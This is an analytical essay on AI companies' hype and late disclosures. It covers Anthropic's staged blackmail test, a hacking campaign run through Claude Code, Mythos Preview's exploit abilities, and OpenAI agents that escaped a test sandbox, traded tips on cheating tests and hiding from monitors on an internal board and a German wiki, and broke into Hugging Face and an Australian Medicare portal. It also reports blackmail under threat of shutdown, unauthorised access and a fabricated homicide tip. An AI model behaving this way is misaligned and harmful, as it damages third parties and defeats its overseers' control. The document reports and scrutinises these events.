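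Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, left out more at the Sydney Dialogue, a forum on security and technology. She said that a model "has extreme reactions" if told it will be shut off, and that it could blackmail the engineer responsible if it had the opportunity. She did not mention that the test's designers had planted evidence of an affair and blocked the model's alternatives to blackmail, or that the model preferred to plead. Those omissions made the result of one elaborate set-up sound like a general habit. When the host asked whether the model had also been "ready to kill someone", McGregor said yes and called it a massive concern.

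Green writes that everything McGregor described had been public in the system card for nine months. The part about killing, however, closely matches a different experiment in *Agentic Misalignment*, and the conversation on stage merged the two into one story about an angry model. In the *Agentic Misalignment* experiment, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Many of the models did so. The researchers called this scenario extremely contrived.

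In early February 2026, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, posted a short clip of the exchange, which drew 3.7 million views on X. The clip did not show how the test worked. Many viewers took it for news, although Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 with newer models by then.

Anthropic's own system card was the obvious place to exaggerate the result if the company had wanted hype, but the card included the conditions. A headline writer, an Anthropic executive and a campaign group each later left some of them out. McGregor's omission is the most useful to a critic because she spoke for the company. ControlAI has no interest in selling Claude, so the clip's success is poor evidence of marketing, though Vinsel might well call it criti-hype.

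Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses an earlier case, a popular story in which OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly tricked a human worker into solving one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI's own system card told the story without mentioning the prompts and other help that people had given the model. Sceptics therefore could not check the conditions in OpenAI's card, as those who doubted the headlines about Opus 4 could in Anthropic's.

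A later test of Mythos Preview was received in the same way as the blackmail test. *Why was Claude Mythos thinking about Mark Fisher?* (González Senosiain, 2026) compares Anthropic's account with an essay in the newspaper El País, in which the model escapes from Anthropic's laboratory and is free on the internet "like an eel". In the test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secure container and send a message to the person in charge. The model did both, but showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems.

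The model also posted details of its method on several obscure websites, which nobody had asked it to do. This is the more worrying part of the test, but a reader who learns that the model was told to escape may dismiss the posts too.

### An espionage campaign without indicators

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers were sponsored by the Chinese state. They had broken the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign.

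That percentage depends heavily on what counts as work. An ordinary scanning program can probe thousands of addresses while a person makes every important choice, yet the program would have done nearly all the work if we counted operations. The number of decision points is more informative, but it came from logs that only Anthropic could see.

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with such a report, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Defenders can search their own records for these to find further victims and check the report. Anthropic published none and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the omission suggested that Anthropic didn't want anyone to catch it out.

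Anthropic may have had few distinctive files to share, because by its account the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools. Confidentiality explains why it didn't name the victims, but neither reason explains why it published no network addresses. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so some outsiders may have been able to check claims that the public could not.

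Dan Tentler, another security specialist, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. If a victim came forward, that would count against Tentler's doubts about the attack, but it wouldn't answer LeCun's accusation about Anthropic's motive.

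Parts of the report do not read like advertising. Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. But a day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The original error exaggerated the AI's speed, which fits a suspicion of hype, but one quickly corrected error in a blog post is weak evidence of a habit of exaggeration.

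The timing is also weaker evidence of hype than it looks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, so it had some freedom to choose when to publish. Its report came five days before Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in the company, and 11 days before it launched Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic launched new models on six dates in 2025, and about 44% of the year's days fell within two weeks of one of them, so many of its publications would fall near a launch by chance.

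Later events made the claimed autonomy much easier to believe. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But all these models were newer than any the hackers could have used in September 2025. These results undercut Tentler's general doubt, but they can't confirm the 30 targets or the 80 to 90% figure. Only records from that campaign could do that, and Anthropic's original report gave outsiders almost none.

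### Mythos Preview and its missing evidence

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let only selected companies and open-source developers use the model, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

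Exploiting a software flaw takes a different skill from finding one, because the attacker has to work out inputs that turn the mistake into control over the machine. When Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. It also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000.

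Carlini and colleagues reported failures too. They thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit, and the model couldn't build a working exploit for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines.

Most of the evidence remained secret because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. Nobody can read a document from its hash, but anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. When Anthropic releases one of these documents, readers will know that it already had the finding in April, but they will still need an expert to tell them whether the flaw is serious.

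Anthropic promised to reveal each finding within 135 days of reporting it to the software's owner, but flaws it hasn't reported have no deadline. After five months, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to the security company VulnCheck.

Critics soon listed what was missing from the 244-page system card. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* pointed out that the card gave no count of previously unknown flaws and no rate of false positives (reported flaws that don't exist). Carlini and colleagues had supplied a little of this in a separate post. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The post extrapolated from these 198 reports to thousands of serious flaws.

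In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that a demonstration had run with a protection turned off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. All three claims are about evidence, and outsiders could test them.

### What outsiders found

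The AI Security Institute, which had early access to Mythos Preview, found that it succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. But the test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

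A month later the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities since its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a better explanation. Some of the first outside tests used an early version, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one from the first day. The early comparisons, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about as good, therefore understated how capable the version Anthropic was withholding was.

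Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the best estimate for Mythos Preview is inconsistent with Marcus's claim that the model was only an incremental improvement. One of its largest gains was on ExploitBench, where standard protections stay on, so his point about the demonstration doesn't account for the result.

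Marcus's argument was stronger on finding flaws. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites an experiment in which the security researcher Stanislav Fort tried eight existing models, and all of them found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Marcus acknowledged that open models did this sort of work in a simplified set-up. A model that called every piece of code faulty would also find a known flaw, so an experiment like Fort's needs to include a false-positive rate just as much as Anthropic's announcement needed to.

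Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was a harder test. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw, along with four false positives. But across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and searching much harder with an older model might have produced a similar jump. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws but an uncertain one in finding them.

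In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic kept asking people to trust it was better supported.

Anthropic's May update supplied the missing false-positive rate, at least for open-source software. According to figures reproduced by longform.social, six security firms had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. The 89% agreement in April had made the model's ratings look more reliable, although the two samples may not be comparable.

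A patch is stronger confirmation because it means somebody outside Anthropic accepted that the flaw was real and changed the code. The Cloud Security Alliance counted only 97 confirmed patches by 22 May, out of 1,596 findings Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers. After five months, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes. Critics found the low number suspicious, but human review is slow, and an unpatched flaw may just be waiting in a queue.

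Khlaaf's objection was therefore fair in April, and later evidence has partly answered it. The evidence is good on exploitation, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. The evidence is weaker on the thousands of flaws that made the headlines.

### Was the restriction good for business?

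Those results don't address Metzger's objection. He said excitement about Mythos as a product had "spread like wildfire" because of the warning, and joked that companies had better pay for access, since only Anthropic was responsible enough to decide who should have it. Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and was reportedly considering going public in October. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two US presidents, told Scientific American that the announcement was a PR success "if nothing else".

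So the warning probably did help Anthropic. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic issued it for that reason. Withholding its best model would normally be evidence of a company's sincerity, because the company gives up sales. But as Entrepreneur Loop notes, Fortune suggested that Mythos might have been too expensive to run for the general public anyway. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell the model widely, it gave up few sales by restricting it, and the restriction is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's records of computing costs from March 2026 would be better evidence on this point than any test of the model.

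On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards, for everyone else. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took the release as a sign that the danger had never been serious, since the world hadn't ended and Anthropic had merely "tacked some guardrails on". But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to give defenders a head start, and the two months before the release may have been that head start. The timing is consistent with either a precaution or a sales campaign that had served its purpose.

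The guardrails are more revealing. When they flagged possible misuse, the less capable Opus 4.8 handled the request instead of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the guardrails triggered so readily that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5. A company that cared only about making its model seem dangerous would have little reason to make its product worse for paying customers. This is some evidence of sincerity, though the weaker model is presumably also cheaper to run. The guardrails also kept outsiders from using the public model to test Anthropic's April claims.

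Within days, the US government placed export controls on both models after someone bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access, according to Masnick and Gellis. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable and then fight the government over it. It argues that Anthropic's actions make commercial sense and that only the company's justifications for them are unusual. If so, critics should compare Anthropic's actions with what a company that never mentioned safety would do in its place. The two would most likely differ on the restriction in April and the guardrails in June.

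Several people saw reason to suspect hype but still took some warnings seriously. Sacks dismissed the blackmail test but thought the hacking claims were "more on the legitimate side". Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified in this case.

Some critics also brought up GPT-2, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who now help lead Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI in 2019. It is fair to hold the false alarm about GPT-2 against them, but it is only a modest reason to doubt the claims about Mythos, especially once a government institute has run its own tests. The GPT-2 warning was a forecast of how other people would behave, whereas most of the Mythos claims were about what the model could already do.

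### The four cases compared

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Blackmail test, May 2025 | Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | People could misuse the full model | Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a staged scenario | Hackers had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets | The model could find and exploit flaws in all major operating systems and browsers |
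| Evidence at the time | Benchmark scores and a small version to test; no misuse | Rates and test conditions | A narrative, without indicators or named victims | Some detailed examples, hashes and 198 reviewed reports; over 99% of flaws unpatched |
| Nearest launch | None; a profit-making arm followed within a month | Same day | Opus 4.5, 11 days later | The announcement itself; public version after two months |
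| Objection to the evidence | OpenAI overestimated the model, and others could copy it | Testers engineered the scenario (Sacks) | Defenders had nothing to check (Beaumont) | Too little evidence (Khlaaf); older models could do much of it (Marcus) |
| Objection to the motive | Media attention | Headlines timed for launches (Sacks) | Rules against open-source models (LeCun) | Demand for a scarce product (Metzger) |
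| Learned later | Convincing text, five copies, no known misuse by the time of OpenAI's report | Other developers' models did the same; rate in real use unknown | Newer models made the autonomy plausible; the campaign's details still rest on Anthropic's word | Large advance in exploitation, uncertain advance in finding flaws |

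## Case histories: late and partial disclosures

In those four cases a company published something striking and critics suspected it of exaggerating. Companies have also kept incidents from the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to the newspaper, the executives saw no need to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't inform the FBI.

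By April 2023 the executives knew enough to brief the whole staff, and they then had 15 months to repair a messaging system, so neither confusion nor unfinished repairs can explain their silence. They had decided that the break-in was the company's own business. That view is defensible when the company is the victim, but much harder to defend when its models have broken into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026, because the owner of those systems also needs to make repairs.

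### Hugging Face, one disclosure at a time

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. They had escaped their test environment by exploiting flaws in the software that gave them limited access to outside programs, and then used login credentials that people had left exposed online. Hugging Face stopped the attack and described it in a post on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

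OpenAI didn't know either. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI published its admission the next day.

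One day is quick, but by then Hugging Face had a clue that pointed directly to OpenAI, so the secret would probably have come out anyway. The speed of the July post is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI does when nobody else has noticed anything.

The post of 21 July identified the company responsible, the test and one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't date the intrusion or describe earlier warning signs. Critics also objected to the wording, starting with the title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Timnit Gebru's objection to calling this a partnership seems fair to me, since the title gives the culprit and the victim the same role and omits that OpenAI's models caused the incident.

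Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI later said that the alert that started its investigation concerned other activity, which was aimed at its own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The alert came three days after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI also described the test environment as "highly isolated", although agents in the same research environment had already reached the internet without permission in May.

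The post ended with praise from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented this praise as the other side of the story. It is weaker evidence than praise from a victim would normally be, because Delangue mainly used the quotation to argue for open development and broad access to AI, which is what Hugging Face sells, and because OpenAI had just given the company access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Hugging Face's own technical account, published on 29 July, is much better evidence.

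OpenAI added two updates in the same week. The "pre-release model" in the original post turned out to be a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The original term had suggested that customers would soon be able to buy something even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so people who read the disclosure as hype would expect this kind of downward correction. But the reported number of outsiders affected went up. During the same incident, the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI had found a few more such cases in other tests.

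Commentators meanwhile disagreed about what kind of event it was. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several arguments for playing it down, such as that OpenAI had switched off the model's usual guardrails or had botched the test environment. The post argues that these miss the central fact that a misaligned AI, one pursuing something other than what its makers intended, had gone rogue. OpenAI later explained that it had used the same distinction between kinds of event to decide what to publish.

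### What people at OpenAI had already seen

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff disclosed that the trouble had begun in May. The technical report of 26 August gave the dates. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, spent a long time looking for a way round this, and left a file on a shared internal server. On 12 May another agent in a similar position wrote a note on that server asking for a file it needed. Within a day other agents found such notes and started adding their own. By 26 May they had used this improvised message board to help them reach the internet.

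Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents already had administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. Responders discovered the takeover the next day, took the server offline and reported the flaw to its developer on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

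Critics can fairly call these missed warnings, but it is harder to establish whether senior people ignored them. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know of the message board or did not see its significance. If true, that would be a textbook case of Vaughan's structural secrecy, but an embarrassed company would write the same thing whether or not it was true. The outside assessors, METR and Redwood Research, looked only at 7 to 13 July, so their work can't settle who knew what in May and June.

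The August report has other gaps. Forlini noted that Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost entirely prose and left out even the messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Some of the wording was still protective. Although the report is about an escape, OpenAI states in one heading that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". It also blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that led other agents astray, although by its own chronology all of these had been present in May.

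OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing in the report that, on 19 July, agents from a different model used leftovers of the earlier attack to regain administrator access to the server, and that other agents took control of more of the research environment. These events did not involve Hugging Face, and outsiders would have had little chance of learning about them. The disclosure makes the models look slightly more impressive, but it embarrasses the company's security team much more.

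### A message board on a German wiki

The next disclosure came from a group of outside researchers called the Nightingale Collective. On 4 September they published a report on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the group reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI's agents had used the wiki for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

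OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says the researchers found that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests that someone at the company noticed and intervened. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that doesn't answer the accusation as Nolan summarises it, which was about executives.

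OpenAI gave a reason for the silence in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to write up in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face break-in had caused security damage to others, so, it said, it followed its ordinary procedure for security incidents and disclosed the break-in the day after it made the connection. On this account, the same sort of behaviour could become public within a day or within months, depending on which department's procedure applied.

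I find this explanation believable for how the wiki episode first went unreported, but much less so for the period after July, when OpenAI had learned that agents who trade tips on a message board can end up breaking into another company. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. A research group can overlook an episode because it doesn't think of it as an incident, but a company that declines a direct question about such episodes has chosen not to answer.

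The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before Reuters started asking questions, the company had hidden the episode from the public but not from its regulator. If it sent the report afterwards, the cover-up reading is considerably stronger.

### From one victim to more than a hundred

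On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents that Gibson (2026) counted as new in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI would lean towards disclosing incidents even when it was unsure how much they mattered.

By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties whose sites or services its models had affected, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It first notified organisations whose security controls the models might have bypassed or whose services or websites they had harmed. OpenAI also published summaries of what the agents had done, without naming anyone. The agents' actions ranged from using exposed credentials to posting material on other people's websites, which OpenAI called "agent spam".

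The number of organisations OpenAI had notified kept growing. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that it had passed 100 by 26 September. Either OpenAI sent a large batch of notices shortly before that date, or the earlier figure of "dozens" had understated the total. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI was working through about 50 petabytes of data and had said the review could take months.

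The July and September counts measure different things, so the rise from one victim to more than a hundred isn't necessarily the upward correction that the cover-up reading predicts. The July post was about one break-in, whereas the September total includes websites where an agent had merely left unwanted text. OpenAI maintained throughout that nothing else it had found was as severe as the Hugging Face attack. A fair comparison would be between July's handful of misused accounts and the number of similar cases in September, but outsiders can't make it because the summaries are anonymous and the total combines different kinds of case.

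OpenAI also disclosed a new kind of harm in its 25 September update. Agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and the company was removing users' images from hosting sites. In August it had written that the Hugging Face activity "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data". Both statements can be true, since the September update covers far more activity, but a customer who had read the August report would have been surprised.

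OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the page that collects these updates, that it had first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and had since concluded that misaligned strategies drove it. Changing the label was an improvement because it gives OpenAI a reason to look for harmful behaviour that involves no hacking, which a security team would have no particular reason to investigate.

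### The Medicare portal

On 23 September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that this was thought to be the first time an AI agent had hacked a government system by itself. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, then got into the Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

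Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government later released. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

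The agency did not learn of the incident for twelve weeks. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it either for roughly the first eight, which raises questions about its monitoring, but it did know for about the last four.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The five-paragraph email it eventually sent to an address for security tips from the public doesn't fit that explanation well. The email offered to supply evidence later, and OpenAI could have written most of it on 12 August.

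The email was also easy to misread. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and wrote that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server follow instructions. An outside researcher reporting a weakness would use much the same language. OpenAI explained only further on that the model had used the weakness to read internal files and create a small test file on the server. The email was accurate, and a careful reader would have understood that an intrusion had already happened. But the opening suggested that the agency should check for a flaw, when it should have been asking what an intruder had done.

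OpenAI had better ways to tell the Australian government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September, almost three weeks after the security team had documented the break-in. Marles said that Altman did not mention it. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, met senior Australian officials on 14 September and doesn't seem to have raised it either. They may have known and chosen not to mention it, or OpenAI may not have told them that its model had hacked the government they were meeting. OpenAI had promised two months earlier to learn from Hugging Face.

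Hashim also criticises OpenAI for leaving the Australian incident out of those it published on 16 September. This is a weaker complaint, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, and naming the site might have sent other attackers to it. OpenAI could still have mentioned a break-in at an unnamed government agency.

Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, and told Altman so by phone. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially affected. OpenAI apologised in a post dated 28 September. In *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, Gibson (2026) read the apology as a concession that the company had bungled its response.

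OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), was clearer than the July post. The company wrote that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation, that it should have handled its response better, and that it was sorry. It also called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge". That may be so, but companies were slow to tell victims about breaches long before AI, and nothing about AI made this four-week delay necessary.

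Albanese responded that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach came to light (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman found the company contrite but noted that Altman had stayed away (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

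### The government's own delay

The released emails are awkward for the Australian government too. OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia staff missed it that day because they checked the inbox only once daily, and they opened it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. After the weekend they began testing whether the vulnerability was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day.

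The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company offered a briefing. Albanese made his announcement on 23 September, which was already 24 September in Australia.

The agency's staff spent some of this time closing the hole while they investigated, and they had no reason to announce it before they had finished. The agency's failure to reply to OpenAI for twelve days is harder to excuse, since OpenAI had the logs that would have shown what its agent did. The delay also makes OpenAI's choice of inbox look worse, because a phone call to any of the officials its executives were meeting would very likely have saved a week.

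The government also had an interest in the timing. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese's version emphasised the company's twelve weeks, which was fair but incomplete. The fullest record of the government's own two weeks came out on 23 November, when the minister Katy Gallagher tabled the documents after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. The prime minister's announcement warrants the same caution as OpenAI's posts, because each side was describing its own conduct. The two accounts are more useful together, because each side had a motive to date the other's mistakes precisely.

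### Google and Anthropic

Google seems to have waited longer than OpenAI did in the Australian case. Hashim, relying on the Wall Street Journal, writes that Google's models hacked other companies (three, according to the Journal's headline) in May and that Google discovered this in July but did not disclose it until the newspaper reported it in mid-September. Slow detection might excuse the delay from May to July but not the roughly two months that followed, although Google may have told the affected companies privately during that time.

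Anthropic's record is better on this point. After OpenAI's July admission, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three intrusions and published them on 30 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. No journalist or victim seems to have forced Anthropic to disclose them, although OpenAI's admission had made it likely that every AI company would be asked about similar incidents.

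On 9 October Anthropic published a further set of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

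Anthropic named none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It acknowledged giving less detail than it otherwise would. It judged the cases "significantly less severe" than those it had reported in July and September, and described their real-world impact as minimal. Readers couldn't check either judgement from the post alone, but Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. A false description would have been risky, because each agency could have contradicted it.

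Some details later became public. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes from the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, which it could not have done. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the 20 visa applications to May and the other 19 to August.

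The applications went unprocessed, which supports Anthropic's view that little harm resulted. But 19 of the 20 were filed after the July search, which had covered only hacking tests and so would not have caught a model filling in forms. Anthropic could have prevented those 19 if someone had noticed the single application in May. OpenAI's August report was also too narrow, because it explained one incident thoroughly while related behaviour went on elsewhere. Hashim cites evidence from the research group Transluce that OpenAI's agents were trying to get into websites as early as 6 March, two months before the earliest event in the report, and as late as 16 September.

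Anthropic's October post doesn't look like hype. An AI that breaks into a database may impress a buyer, but one that invents a murder witness or files a stranger's visa form is defective.

### Which delays have an innocent explanation

Companies usually give some combination of four reasons for a late disclosure: they were slow to detect the incident, they were unsure who was responsible, they had to fix the vulnerability first, or their lawyers advised caution. The first reason applies to the time before the company found out and the others to the time after, so it helps to split each delay at that point.

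| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to telling the victim | From detection to public disclosure | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Unknown | OpenAI was the victim | At least 15 months | The New York Times |
| Hugging Face | About a week | Same day | One day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Weeks, according to employees | Reuters and the Nightingale Collective |
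| Medicare portal | Up to eight weeks | At least four weeks | About six weeks | The Australian prime minister |
| Google's break-ins | About two months | Unknown | About two months | The Wall Street Journal |

Slow detection accounts for almost all of the delay over Hugging Face and up to two-thirds of the time that Services Australia waited. The rest of each delay came after the company found out. Companies are also partly responsible for slow detection, because they decide how much to spend on monitoring their models.

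Uncertain attribution is a good reason for delay in only one of these cases. Hugging Face had found an attack but didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. In the Australian case, OpenAI started from its own records, so it knew from the beginning that the agent was its own. It may well have been unsure what the agent had taken, but uncertainty about the extent of the damage hadn't stopped it in July, when it published what it called preliminary findings within a day.

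In computer security, whoever finds a flaw normally tells the owner privately and allows time to repair it before publishing. This practice justifies the two weeks in which Australia's government knew and the public didn't, and Anthropic's decision to leave out technical details in October. It counts against OpenAI's four weeks of silence towards Services Australia, because only the agency could repair its portal, and it had no reason to try until it heard from OpenAI. Any other attacker who found the flaw in August could have used it. The practice doesn't apply to the wiki, because anyone may edit it and publicity could not have exposed a secret flaw.

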